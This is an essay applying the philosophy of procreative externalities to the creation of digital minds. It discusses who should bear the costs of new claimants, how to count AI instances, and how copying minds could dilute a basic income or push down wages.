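# The costs of new people as a model for the costs of creating digital minds

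## What a procreative externality is, and how the idea extends to digital minds

In the simplest example of a procreative externality, two people share a fixed stock of resources equally, and then one of them has a child with an equal claim to it. If the stock is worth 60 units, the two start with 30 each. When the child takes an equal share, everyone has 20. Both adults have lost 10 units, though only the parent chose to have the child. A grandchild would reduce each share to 15. The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti uses these numbers in *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children* to ask who ought to bear the loss. In general, if n people hold equal shares of a stock R, one newcomer reduces each share from R/n to R/(n + 1), and the combined losses of the n earlier holders equal the newcomer's share.

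In economics, an externality is an effect of someone's choice on others that the chooser neither pays for nor is paid for, such as the smoke from a factory or the pollination that a beekeeper's hives give the orchard next door. A procreative externality is the net effect, good or bad, that bringing a new person into existence has on people other than the new person and the creators. A creator is whoever makes the decision, ordinarily a parent but possibly a firm, a state or a digital mind. The effect is net because newcomers also work and invent things. Olsaretti points out that a larger population may cooperate to produce a larger stock, so that each person has a smaller fraction of it but a larger amount. In the 60-unit case, the break-even point is a child who adds 30 units, because three people then share 90 and each still has 30.

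A claimant is a being to whom others owe something, morally or legally, such as resources, protection or a vote. A digital mind is a mind running on computer hardware, such as an AI or an emulation (a working software copy of a particular human brain). The term here covers only minds whose interests matter morally, so every digital mind is a claimant, with at least a claim against cruelty. Olsaretti divides the costs of a child into the costs of care, meaning the time and money it takes to raise an infant, and the costs of an added member, which include whatever justice entitles the grown person to. A digital mind may need almost no raising, so nearly all of its cost to others would be the cost of an added member.

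Thomas Malthus gave the worry about newcomers its best-known form in 1798, and John Stuart Mill complained in the following century that large families hold down wages. The worry returned in the 1960s and 1970s, when the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast mass famine and the ecologist Garrett Hardin compared rich countries to lifeboats with limited room. The famines that followed were far smaller than Ehrlich had forecast, which is a reason to be careful with any argument that treats the stock of resources as fixed. Meanwhile, philosophers had begun to ask a different question, whether utilitarians must favour creating happy people. Jan Narveson argued in 1967 that they need not.

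Around 1980, political philosophers began to ask who should pay the costs of children. In *Children as negative externalities?*, Olsaretti examines the view that parents must cover the full costs because it would be unfair for non-parents to bear them, and she finds the justifications for this view inadequate. The debate has since extended to climate change. In *My Child, Whose Emissions?*, Olsaretti and Trifan (2025) examine the thesis that having children in a rich country is morally on a par with "eco-gluttony", and they accept only a looser version of it.

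### The argument in five steps

Applied to digital minds, the complaint about newcomers runs as follows.

1. A new claimant makes existing people worse off.
2. Existing people have a complaint about that.
3. The complaint can outweigh the liberty to create.
4. Digital minds resemble children in the relevant respects.
5. So existing humans may restrict the creation of digital minds.

Step 1 is a factual claim, and it would be false of the break-even child. Step 2 is a moral claim. Its best-known statement is a passage by the legal philosopher Eric Rakowski, which *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice* (Elford 2023) describes as a touchstone for one side of the debate. Rakowski wrote that babies "are not brought by storks whose whims are beyond our control". Particular people decide to have them, or carelessly end up with them, and he thought it unjust that everyone else should then have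 to settle for less than a fair share. *Equality and the Duties of Procreators* (Vallentyne 2002) states the claim more exactly, saying that procreators' only special duty to third parties is to ensure that their offspring do not disadvantage those parties, either by violating their rights or by adversely affecting their rights and duties of equality.

Elford's own contribution is to separate two complaints that are often made together. One is that it is unfair for anyone to be worse off than others except through their own choices. The other is that people have claims against bearing the costs of what somebody else chose. In the 60-unit case, the non-parent, the parent and the child each have 20 after the child takes a share, so a complaint about inequality between them has no basis. The non-parent can still object that she used to have 30. Whether her loss is an injustice depends on whether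 she was entitled to 30 no matter who came later, and a commitment to equality does not settle this by itself.

There is also a gap between steps 2 and 3, because a complaint about a cost may be a good reason to charge the creator but a poor reason to stop the creator. Paula Casal and Andrew Williams, two of the leading defenders of the complaint, hold in a sentence Elford quotes that some injustice exists when society redistributes resources to other people's children, but that potential parents should remain free to decide whether to enlarge their families. Olsaretti, who rejects their view of who should pay, likewise assumes a moral right to choose whether to procreate, which includes a claim against interference. She holds that duties to the child and some rights of third parties limit this right. The disagreement is over how much freedom those limits leave.

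### How digital minds would reproduce

Step 4 draws mainly on the work of Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who were both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when they wrote *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). In it, they argue that digital minds could have far stronger claims to resources and influence than humans have. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary", and they list nine routes by which digital minds might become one, from faster thought to more intense pleasure. The least exotic route, sheer numbers, matters most for the comparison with children, because the claims of many digital minds would add up even if each mind's claim were no stronger than an ordinary human's.

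Shulman and Bostrom argue that the conflict arises even for people who reject utilitarianism, because three ordinary commitments (equal access to state benefits, political equality and reproductive liberty) are enough to produce it. They do not oppose digital minds. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. The split is about 99.99% as good as the best outcome for someone who adds up welfare. They guess that it may also be over 90% as good as the best outcome from an ordinary human standpoint, because digital minds would make the total so much larger. They worry about how to keep such a settlement stable once one party vastly outnumbers the other, which is why they consider limits on reproduction.

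Shulman and Bostrom's account of reproduction starts from the fact that anyone with spare hardware can copy software quickly and exactly. A human couple needs nine months to produce an infant, who then takes many years to become an adult, while a copied mind is mature from the start. If every mind were copied once a day, one mind would become more than a billion in thirty days. Hardware would run out long before that, so in practice the population would grow only as fast as the hardware. But they expect hardware to grow quickly too, since building more machines is profitable as long as the minds running on them earn more than the machines cost. Population changes that take humans centuries could then happen within a fraction of one human lifetime. They also expect each mind to be cheap to keep, with no need for housing, transport or clean air. An owner could also delete a mind and immediately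 replace it with a newer model, so the population might include enormous numbers of very short lives.

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. They think societies would probably restrict how fast people could reproduce, because otherwise a few people who could not support their offspring would soon bankrupt any welfare system. If such limits would be acceptable for humans who could reproduce that quickly, similar limits may be acceptable for digital minds that actually can.

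This means step 4 compares digital minds with children as they would be if anyone could produce them by the minute, rather than with actual children, who arrive slowly and mostly to people who mean to look after them. That seems to me the right comparison as far as numbers go, but it leaves out much of the familiar ethics of procreation. The thought experiment is also partly a prediction about what legislatures would do, and its moral force depends on the reader's agreeing that they would be right. In a later list of theses, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) describe the contrast as one of timing, since a universal safety net would require rules on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run". They add that the creators may be profit-seeking firms or states, without the sympathies that usually restrain parents.

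How soon any of this might happen is guesswork. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, published by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, went through the likely uses of digital minds (virtual friends, assistants, game characters, researchers) and estimated how many of each people would want. The median total is about 5 million in 2030 and 1.3 billion in 2050. With every category at the top of its range, the 2050 figure is 91 billion. Shiller doubts that computing power will be the main constraint and expects demand to run out first. This mostly doesn't conflict with Shulman and Bostrom, because his model covers products that customers want, while they worry about free agents that might reproduce if no regulation prevented them. Shiller notes that such reproduction could lead to very large numbers, but his model leaves it out.

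### A test for claim-based costs

Some of the costs a digital mind would impose on other people don't depend on its being a mind. A data centre draws the same electricity whether or not anything inside it has interests. A share of a basic income is different, because nobody would owe one to software without interests. To tell the two kinds of cost apart, we can ask whether a machine with no interests would impose the same cost by doing the same things. If it would, the cost gives no reason against creating claimants in particular, although it may be a reason against building machines of that sort at all. Otherwise, the cost is claim-based, meaning that existing people bear it only because the newcomer has moral or legal claims.

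Olsaretti describes a similar category, "justice-based costs", which people must bear to give children and the adults they become what justice entitles them to. Writers on human procreation have had less need to distinguish these costs from the costs of adding a worker, since nobody can have the adult worker without the person. Makers of AI may be able to get the work without creating a being with claims of justice. Shiller thinks that many present uses of AI, such as writing code and answering questions, may not require a digital mind, and he leaves open whether innovative research or a whole office job would. If a tool can do the work, a creator who builds a digital mind with such claims has chosen an avoidable cost.

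The test is only a way of sorting costs, and it has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that a machine could behave just as a digital mind does and yet have no interests. Bostrom and Shulman add "if possible" when they discuss systems that mimic suffering without any capacity for welfare. If such a machine is impossible, we can still ask which part of a cost comes from the newcomer's claims, but nobody could follow the advice to "build the tool instead". Second, many costs are mixed. In a power shortage, the owner of an ordinary machine can switch it off without wronging anyone, but switching off a digital mind might be closer to a killing. So the electricity a digital mind uses is not a claim-based cost, but part of the difficulty of cutting that use is.

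### How many newcomers are there?

For human beings, we can find the n in the opening formula by counting people, but there is no agreed way to count digital minds. Companies can clone a system, split it into diverging versions or move it between machines. Shiller observes that tying individuals to hardware fails when the same hardware runs several models. One model on one cluster of chips might also provide conversation for a hundred virtual friends. Shiller therefore counts roles, so a hundred users with one friend each make a hundred digital minds, regardless of the models and hardware involved. He also mentions other measures of scale, including the amount of computation done and the amount of welfare at stake.

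Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out the main candidates for language models, the systems behind today's chatbots:

- The model is the abstract function that its architecture and trained weights define. There is one of these however many people use it.
- A physical instance is a particular piece of hardware running the model. One conversation may pass through servers in several states, and one chip may handle many conversations at once.
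- A virtual instance is the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware.
- A thread is a chain of virtual instances that take over one conversation from each other, even when the system switches models midway.

Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance is the strongest of these candidates, and they add two more based on the persona a model adopts. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all four because he thinks too little psychological connection links one step of a conversation to the next. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), a proposal for handling uncertainty about machine consciousness, treats each running instance as a separate subject but allows that instances sharing information might form a larger whole.

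*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, proposes looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. It concedes that these bundles are hard to isolate when systems from different companies work together.

When a stock is divided equally, it matters whether the claimant is the model or each conversation. Suppose a million humans have equal shares, and we add one model holding a million conversations. If the model is the claimant, each human share falls by about a millionth. If each conversation is a claimant, each human share falls by half. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the original person running in a second place. They do hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. On that view, a second copy that counts as the same person could double the welfare at stake without adding a voter.

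The problem of counting digital minds affects only claim-based costs, where the count can determine whether there is a serious cost at all. It doesn't affect costs that a machine with no interests would also impose. For example, we can measure a building's electricity use without knowing whether it houses one mind, a million or none.

Researchers also dispute whether any present system is a claimant. Shiller calls digital minds "largely hypothetical" for now, and thinks current systems could matter morally only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems meet their requirements in some non-obvious way. His projections do not settle the question, because they count systems by observable traits, such as stable goals and a consistent personality, which a system could have without having interests. Bostrom and Shulman say only that it is not obvious whether present or near-term AIs are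 conscious to some degree. Beckmann and Butlin find enough evidence of mind-like states to make the search for the minds worthwhile, which is a weaker claim than that such minds exist. The five-step argument therefore applies to digital minds only if someone creates some that have real claims. A reader who thinks that no computer could ever have interests can accept everything the argument says about children and still find no claimants for step 5 to restrict.

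## Smaller shares of a fixed stock, and who should pay for newcomers

If a newcomer has a claim to a share of resources, that share must come out of somebody's holdings. There are two main views about whose. Under Socialisation, all members of a society share the cost of its new members. Under Parental Provision, parents must bear the full net cost of their children, so that non-parents' shares do not shrink. The table shows lifetime shares of Olsaretti's stock of 60 units through two births under each arrangement. For simplicity, she assumes that each child has one parent and that newcomers add nothing to the stock.

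| | Two adults | After a child | After a grandchild |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Socialisation** | | | |
| Non-parent | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Parent | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Child | – | 20 | 15 |
| Grandchild | – | – | 15 |
| **Parental Provision** | | | |
| Non-parent | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Parent | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Child | – | 30 | 0 |
| Grandchild | – | – | 30 |

Under Socialisation the shares stay equal, but the non-parent loses half of hers to two births she had no part in. Under Parental Provision she keeps all 30 units. The parent gives 30 units to the child and has nothing left, and the child later does the same for the grandchild. The family only ever has one full share to pass down, so a parent who wanted two children could not provide for both. When the stock is fixed, then, a rule about who provides for children also limits how many children people may have. Olsaretti herself draws the implication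 that justice would require would-be parents who could not provide for a child to remain childless.

### The case for charging parents

Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne defend Parental Provision by comparing procreation with spending, in a passage that Olsaretti quotes. Suppose that A, who holds 30 of the 60 units, uses up 20 of them. He has 10 left and his neighbour has 30. A cannot demand that they split the remaining 40 equally, because he had a right to an equal share at the start, not a permanent right to one. Suppose instead that A keeps his units but creates another adult. Splitting the stock three ways would take 10 units from the neighbour, the same number she would have lost by splitting the remaining 40 with A. Steiner and Vallentyne think A's demand for a three-way split is no more plausible than his demand in the first case.

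A might protest that raising a child is a worthier use of resources than whatever he would have bought. Defenders of the view rule out this reply because they think justice should not rest on ideas of the good life that some reasonable people reject. Tomlin (2015), in *Should Kids Pay Their Own Way?*, illustrates their point with a pet. A couple who arrange for an animal to be born and then keep it cannot fairly expect their neighbours to help pay the vet's bills.

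The comparison with spending leaves out the child's claim, though. Once A has used up his 20 units, they are gone, and only A is asking for more. After he procreates, all 60 units still exist, and the child, who chose nothing, needs a share. Elford similarly says that sharing the cost of children adds new claimants and does not devote more resources to the parents' own lives. Steiner and Vallentyne can answer that A should provide for the child out of his own 30, but this assumes that the cost was his to begin with, which the comparison was supposed to establish.

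Other defenders charge parents for slightly different things. Bruce Ackerman imagines a million settlers with a million grains of manna, an all-purpose resource. They may have two million children if they invest well enough to have two million grains ready when the children come of age. Rakowski, in the passage about storks, holds careless parents liable as well as deliberate ones. Casal and Williams build on Ronald Dworkin's theory of equality, in which shipwreck survivors bid for an island's goods with clamshells until nobody prefers anyone else's bundle. The bids measure what other people give up when someone takes a bundle, and Casal and Williams conclude that a child's share should ideally come only from the parents' bundle. They accept that children who benefit other people may impose no such cost.

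In his own chapter, Vallentyne counts life prospects instead of units of resources. A child who starts with below-average prospects has a claim to help, so other people must either give up more or lose help they would otherwise have received. He calls these the "equality costs" of procreation and argues that the procreators must cover them. Without such a duty, one person could clone millions of offspring with lives barely worth living, and everyone else would become poor by helping them. He finds it grossly implausible that anyone may do this, and he adds that the issues are basically the same for creating any being with moral standing.

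Creating millions of clones is a far-fetched example in a book about children, but it is close to the ordinary case for software. Still, the example shows only that nobody may create new people without limit at others' expense, which is less than he concludes from it. A rule under which society paid for the first two children and parents paid for the rest would also stop the cloner.

### Whether fairness requires it

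Elford denies that fairness alone supports any of these versions. Suppose Michael and Martellus have 10 units each, and Michael gives Martellus 5 of his. Martellus is now three times as well off as Michael through luck, yet Michael has no complaint, because he could have kept his units. Likewise, a non-parent who helps to pay for other people's children has no complaint of unfairness if she had an equal opportunity to have children on the same terms. She does end up with less, but other people's choices often leave us worse off (every Saturday shopper makes the shops more crowded), and nobody thinks that people must make up for all the losses their choices cause.

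So a defender of Parental Provision has to explain why the costs of having children are among those that should fall on the people who choose them. Elford suggests that a theory of who should bear which costs might support the opposite conclusion. It seems wrong to charge firefighters for injuries they suffer at a fire, because they made a kind of choice that usually benefits the community, and having children may be that kind of choice too.

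Both points are weaker when the creator is an AI company. Few people could afford to create digital minds in large numbers, so most people sharing the cost would never have had the opportunity that makes sharing fair on Elford's account. He concedes that real opportunities for parenthood are far from equal, but a childless worker's opportunities differ much more from a data centre owner's than from a parent's. Nobody yet knows whether creating digital minds usually benefits the public the way firefighting does.

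### Worse off than what?

Under Parental Provision, other people's children must not make a non-parent worse off than she was before the child arrived (a historical baseline) or than she would have been if the child had never arrived (a counterfactual baseline). Olsaretti notes that the view's defenders don't make clear which baseline they are using, perhaps because the two coincide in their examples. With a constant stock of 60, for example, the non-parent had 30 before the child arrived and would still have had 30 without the child.

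The historical and counterfactual baselines can give different results when the stock is changing. Suppose two humans hold 30 units each, and AI tools with no interests then raise the stock from 60 to 600. Without newcomers, each human would have 300. A firm then creates 18 digital minds that add nothing further, and an equal division among the 20 claimants gives everyone 30. Each human has lost nothing relative to the historical baseline of 30, but has lost 270 relative to the counterfactual baseline of 300.

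A historical baseline would let creators use up all future gains in wealth as long as nobody fell below today's level. The counterfactual baseline therefore seems the better measure of what other people have lost because of a creator, but using it requires judging what would have happened otherwise. If the 18 minds had produced the extra 540 units, each human would have had only 30 without them and would have lost nothing by either baseline. Olsaretti raises a related difficulty about human newcomers, which is that most of what people now count as their fair shares is the product of other people's children.

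### Whom citizens would owe

Olsaretti also objects that Parental Provision changes who owes justice to whom. If non-parents have a right not to lose anything to other people's children, then ideally each person would have a claim to a fair share only against her own parents. Citizens would still have to support the institutions that make parents pay, much as they support the criminal law, and to step in when parents could not pay. But stepping in would be a last resort, since it would do non-parents an injustice in order to prevent a worse injustice to the child. Olsaretti thinks this abandons the idea that citizens should share one another's fate, which she takes from John Rawls and regards as a core commitment of egalitarian justice.

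The same reasoning applies to people not yet born. Suppose the parent and the non-parent die just as the next person appears, fully grown, and claims a share. The two could have used up 30 units each if nobody were coming, but now they should together leave 20 behind. The next generation is therefore a cost to the non-parent, and under Parental Provision she may refuse to bear it. On this principle, environmentalists who condemn procreation as "eco-gluttony" would have to accept that a childless person who overconsumes does nothing wrong.

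The objection is weaker against Vallentyne than against the simple version in the table. He holds that every child has equality rights against everyone, and that procreators have a separate debt to third parties for what those rights cost them. Similarly, a hospital owes treatment to the victim of a careless driver, but the driver should pay the bill. Vallentyne also bases the size of this debt on the child's prospects at the outset. If lightning unpredictably strikes her later, everyone has a duty to help. Citizens would therefore still owe one another protection against much bad luck.

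The childless glutton may use up her own 30 units but not the parent's 30, which the child will need. This limits the damage, but it does not answer someone who thinks that all members of a society should give up something for the generation that will continue it, because in Vallentyne's ideal case the procreators cover the whole debt.

This last thought is less persuasive when a company makes minds for sale. A society needs children to continue, but it can continue without any particular firm's products, so citizens could reasonably want the firm to meet the cost. The digital mind has more reason to share Olsaretti's worry, because if its only claims of justice were against its maker, it would depend entirely on a firm that profits from its work. Vallentyne's arrangement would protect it better, because the mind could claim its share from society, which could then bill the firm.

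### Charging the newcomer

Tomlin proposes that children themselves should, once grown, pay part of the cost. His question concerns only the costs of care, and not the share that the grown child can claim. The person who most obviously benefits from an upbringing is the child, and people sometimes owe a contribution for benefits they never asked for. In his main example, machines hold people captive in a simulation, as in the film *The Matrix*, and an expensive rescue frees them. Nobody could have asked the captives in advance whether they would pay, and it seems reasonable to ask them for a contribution afterwards. A passing hairdresser who gave them a trim could not charge for it, because the haircut was inessential and could have waited. Tomlin concludes that someone may owe payment for a benefit without having agreed to it if three conditions hold:

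- The benefit is essential to an acceptable life.
- The recipient could not give consent at the time.
- Waiting until she could consent was impossible or unreasonable.

Tomlin argues that parents are not liable for the whole cost of a child's needs just because they created those needs. If Bart wrongfully knocks Lisa into a coma, he must pay for her treatment. But if he pulls her out of a river at great risk to himself, and she then needs expensive treatment, he does not have to pay, even though nobody would have owed her treatment if he had not rescued her. Tomlin's proposal therefore still holds if creating a child does not harm the child, as most people believe of ordinary procreation. He thinks it would most likely divide the costs between parents and children, since both benefit.

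A firm that makes digital minds might use this argument to try to bill each mind for its own training, but the conditions are harder to meet there. A copied mind has no childhood in which others must supply benefits before it can agree to them. The firm could ask for its agreement almost immediately, although an agreement to pay would mean little if the alternative were deletion. A mind that developed slowly through training might pass through something like childhood, and Tomlin's conditions could hold in that case. But Bart risks his life to save Lisa, whereas a firm that creates a mind to sell its labour has already arranged to be paid. A large enough debt would also cancel whatever share the mind received.

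### What a firm would owe

Under Parental Provision, a firm that creates a digital mind must ensure that nobody else's share shrinks, and the obvious way to do this is to endow the mind with a fair share at the outset. The size of that share depends on what justice should equalise. Suppose that 100 humans hold 1 unit each. If people have equal claims to resources, each new mind also needs 1 unit, but if they have equal claims to a good life, it may need much less. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, a month of human life takes as much energy as 120 months of digital life, and a mind might need less than a hundredth of a unit to live as well as a human does on 1.

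Vallentyne's version is of the second kind. A firm would owe other people nothing for equality costs if its minds could expect lives of at least average quality, but it would owe a good deal for minds it expected to discard. Vallentyne measures a being's prospects when it first acquires moral standing and weights each possible future by its probability, so a plan to replace a mind after six months counts from the start. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind that could live a long time but will die young may have an especially strong claim to resources.

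The firm might reply that its minds will support themselves by working. Parental Provision covers only net costs, so a mind that lives on its wages may need no endowment if it keeps them. If the firm takes the wages, the mind still lacks a share. Wages may also be too low, since Shulman and Bostrom warn that competition could push them below what humans and obsolete digital minds need to survive.

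Firms also differ from parents in how much they own. Philosophers who defend Parental Provision assume that everyone starts with a just share. A duty to pass on 30 units severely limits a parent who holds 30. But a company with a million times an ordinary share could endow a million minds and comply in full, so the rule would limit it far less.

### When the creator cannot pay

Unlike a bankrupt parent, who may earn again and contribute later, a bankrupt firm may cease to exist, leaving digital minds with claims but no maker to meet them. These minds did not choose their maker, so everyone else has the same fallback duty to them as to children whose parents cannot pay.

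Other parties might have to pay before the public does. Vallentyne uses "procreative parent" for whoever bears ultimate responsibility for a new being's existence, which may include the staff of a fertility clinic or the people who arranged for its services. By the same reasoning, if a firm that made digital minds failed, its investors or a customer who ordered the minds might remain liable. Tomlin reports that Matthew Clayton would spread the costs of child-rearing among parents, as insurance does. If all creators of digital minds paid into a common fund, the other firms would cover one firm's failure before taxpayers did. Bonds posted in advance would have a similar effect. Rawls discussed a case where a whole country is responsible. He thought that if two peoples start out equal and one becomes poorer because its policies favour large families, it would be unjust to make the richer one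 share its wealth to close the gap.

A mind that copies itself is both a claimant and a creator. Suppose it holds 1 unit and each copy counts as a new claimant. It can give its unit to the first copy and keep nothing, or divide the unit and leave both short. If the minds kept copying themselves and dividing the unit equally, after nine doublings there would be 512 minds with about 0.002 units each. The copies did not choose this either, so they could also claim resources from everyone else. Non-creators would then be providing for nearly all the newcomers, as they would under Socialisation. Parental Provision would protect non-creators only if somebody enforced it before the copying.

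It is also unclear whether the copying mind should bear all the blame. In Olsaretti's table, the grandparent owes the grandchild nothing because the child decided to procreate. But Vallentyne holds procreators partly liable when their adult offspring violate other people's rights, in proportion to how much they contributed to the risk. Under his principle, a firm that built a mind with a strong disposition to copy itself would have to answer for the copies. If a thief copied the mind, the thief would be liable, not the mind. Vallentyne says that people cloned against their will have no special duties to the clone.

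### A basic income for minds that multiply

Shulman and Bostrom apply the problem of shrinking shares to universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone out of taxation that is often proposed as a way to support humans if AI takes their jobs. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to the income as humans and can reproduce quickly, the money could soon run out. Equal payments would fall below what a human needs to live, towards the much lower cost of running a digital mind. Directing the money to wherever it did the most good would be no better for humans, because the amount that keeps a human alive for one more day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

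Shulman and Bostrom see no solution except some combination of favouring humans and restricting the reproduction of digital minds. States already favour their own citizens over needier foreigners, and a government could refuse to pay digital minds. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing many human groups. They also point out that a digital mind working as someone's assistant may belong more closely to that person's society than a stranger on the other side of the world does.

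In a small example, nine doublings of a single digital mind are enough to push humans below subsistence. A fund pays out 100 units a year, split equally among 100 humans who each need 0.2 units a year to survive. If d digital minds also receive equal shares, each payment is 100/(100 + d), which falls to 0.2 when d is 400. If one mind and all its copies double every day, there are 256 of them after eight days and the payment is 0.28. After nine days there are 512 and the payment is 0.16. A shortage of hardware would slow the doubling, but the threshold would still be 400.

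The growth need not stop there. If a digital mind costs 0.01 a year to run, each new copy receives more than it costs until there are 9,900 digital minds, so the fund would be paying for the growth in claimants. At that point everyone receives 0.01, a twentieth of what a human needs.

A larger fund delays the result by only a few doublings. Doubling the fund to 200 units raises the threshold to 900 digital minds, which the population passes at its tenth doubling. Multiplying the original fund by ten raises the threshold to 4,900, which the population passes at its thirteenth. In the long run, the payment depends on whether the fund grows as fast as the number of claimants. If the fund grows by half each time the number of digital minds doubles, the payment at first rises, to about 7.5 units after the seventh doubling, because humans still make up a large part of the claimants. It then falls,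 dropping below 0.2 at the twenty-second doubling. If the fund doubled whenever the number of digital minds did, the payment would rise at every step.

The minds might also enlarge the fund through their own taxes. If each adds v units a year, the payment is (100 + vd)/(100 + d), which approaches v as the number of minds grows. When v is 1, the payment stays at 1. When v is 0.2, humans never fall below subsistence, but they can lose almost four-fifths of their income. When v is 0.1, the payment falls to the subsistence level of 0.2 at 800 minds, and the number of minds passes 800 at the tenth doubling. Under Parental Provision, the creators would have to make up the difference by paying 1 − v a year for each mind. Everyone would then still receive 1 unit, however many minds there were.

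## Competition for work and effects on total output

Newcomers who earn a living add to what everyone shares, but they also compete for work with the people already there. In a passage of *On Liberty* that Olsaretti quotes, John Stuart Mill argues that in a country that is overpopulated or close to it, having more than a very small number of children lowers wages and is therefore "a serious offence against all who live by the remuneration of their labour". He concluded that the state could forbid couples to marry until they showed that they could support a family. This restriction would only partly address the competition for work, because a couple who can support ten children will still add ten workers to the labour market.

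The complaint is also hard to reconcile with Mill's claim, earlier in the same chapter, that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession profits from other people's loss, but the disappointed competitors have no legal or moral right to be spared it. Together, the two views imply that a stranger who takes a clerk's job does not wrong the clerk, but the stranger's parents may have wronged the clerk by having the stranger. Mill could answer that open competition serves the general interest, while extra workers in an overpopulated country do not.

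### Losses through prices

A pecuniary externality is an effect on others that works only through prices or wages. Suppose that ten plumbers in a town each work 40 hours a week at 50 dollars an hour. An eleventh starts work, and the price falls to 45 dollars. If the original ten still work 400 hours in total, they lose 2,000 dollars a week and their customers save the same amount. Customers also buy extra hours that they would not have bought at 50 dollars, so the town as a whole gains. If the market is competitive, economists therefore see no inefficiency in the plumbers' loss and no reason to charge the newcomer for it. Factory smoke is different because the harm to the neighbours' health is not matched by an equal gain to someone else.

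Many philosophers reach a similar conclusion by thinking about rights. A plumber has a right to offer her work, but she has no right to keep getting 50 dollars for it, because that would be a right to stop other people from offering theirs. On this view, neither the newcomer nor the newcomer's parents have taken anything that belonged to her.

The economic argument shows that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but not that they will. It also assumes that people can insure themselves against losing their trade, and mostly they can't. The argument from rights is weakest when someone can't live on what her work now sells for. A plumber whose price drops from 50 dollars to 45 is disappointed, but if it drops to 2 dollars and she owns nothing else, she may starve even though her town has grown richer. Even then, her complaint may be against everyone who has gained and does not help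 her, rather than against the newcomer's parents in particular.

Human newcomers rarely have such a drastic effect, because they arrive slowly and hire workers, such as plumbers, as well as competing with them. Wages stay lower only if something else that workers need, such as land or machinery, doesn't grow as fast as the number of workers.

### How copying lowers wages

Digital minds could push wages much lower. Shulman and Bostrom briefly describe how this could happen, drawing on *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) by the economist Robin Hanson and *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones.

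1. Someone develops a digital worker that can do a certain job as well as a human can.
2. Another copy costs only the hardware and power that it runs on. As long as a copy earns more than this, its owner profits by making one more.
3. The copies compete with each other and with human workers, so the wage for the job falls.
4. Copying stops when the wage has fallen to the running cost.
5. No employer will then pay a human more than it would cost to have a digital worker do the same work.

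If a digital worker costs c dollars an hour to run and does k human hours of work in that time, a human can earn at most c/k dollars an hour. If the hardware costs 8 dollars an hour and the digital worker does four human hours of work in that time, the cap is 2 dollars an hour. If the cost of hardware then halves five times, the cap falls to about 6 cents. Faster minds would not lower the cap in the same way. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that running a mind twice as fast would take nearly twice the hardware budget, so c would nearly double as k doubled, and the cap would barely change.

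The digital workers don't grow rich either, since they earn 8 dollars an hour and cost 8 dollars an hour to run. Shulman and Bostrom expect wages to move towards the subsistence level of a machine as natural resources become the limiting factor. Humans would compete for some of the same land and energy, so their living costs could rise while their wages fell. A digital worker at subsistence also spends its earnings on electricity and chips, so unlike the eleventh plumber, it gives human workers very little business.

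### What could keep human wages up

The cap depends on two strong assumptions. One is perfect substitution, which means employers and customers don't care who does the job. But people may want a human nurse or priest even when a digital one would be cheaper. Substitution is also imperfect as long as machines can do only part of a job. Suppose a house survey takes one hour of inspection, which only a human can do, and nine hours of paperwork. If software does the paperwork for almost nothing, surveys become cheaper, customers order more of them, and an hour of inspection may be worth more.

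In Hanson's model, wages rise at first, as machines make the remaining human work more productive, but can fall once machines take over most jobs. Aghion, Jones and Jones stress that essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back the growth of the whole economy. Anyone who could do those tasks would earn well.

The other assumption is free copying, which means anyone can add another digital worker for the cost of making and powering the hardware. But if hardware is scarce, its real cost is what it could earn elsewhere. Suppose an hour of computing could either earn 400 dollars in drug design or do four hours of bookkeeping. Nobody would use it for bookkeeping for less than 400 dollars, so a human bookkeeper could charge up to 100 dollars an hour.

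In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computing power can do all valuable work. In his model, wages tend towards the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, which is 100 dollars in the bookkeeper's case. Humans may keep some of the less essential jobs, but the share of income that goes to wages tends to zero as computing power expands. This share can fall without anyone's wage falling. If every wage stays the same and total wages remain at 100 while output grows from 150 to 15,000, the workers' share drops from two-thirds to less than 1 per cent.

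Copying digital minds would lead to starvation wages only if hardware became plentiful faster than people found valuable uses for it, and nobody knows whether it will.

### Whether tools would do the same

A machine with no interests that did four hours of work for 8 dollars would hold human wages down to the same 2 dollars an hour, so the fall in wages is not a claim-based cost. If a tool can do a job, a law that banned digital minds but allowed tools would not save that job. Mill's complaint, applied to software, is about automation in general.

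The claims of digital minds might even reduce competition for work. If the law gave each mind half its running time to itself, an hour of its work would cost 16 dollars instead of 8, and the cap on human wages would double to 4 dollars. Firms might then switch to tools, which would bring the cap back to 2 dollars.

Claims do change the effect on total output, though. Suppose a copy's work is worth $8.50 an hour, the copy costs $8 to run, and other people owe it protection or support worth $1. The firm gains 50 cents by making the copy, and other people lose a dollar. Leaving aside what the copy's life is worth to the copy itself, this is a net loss of 50 cents, whereas a tool doing the same work would bring a net gain of 50 cents. Firms keep copying until the last copy's work is worth only its running cost, so they will make some copies that cause a net loss unless they have to pay the dollar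 themselves.

### Children as public goods

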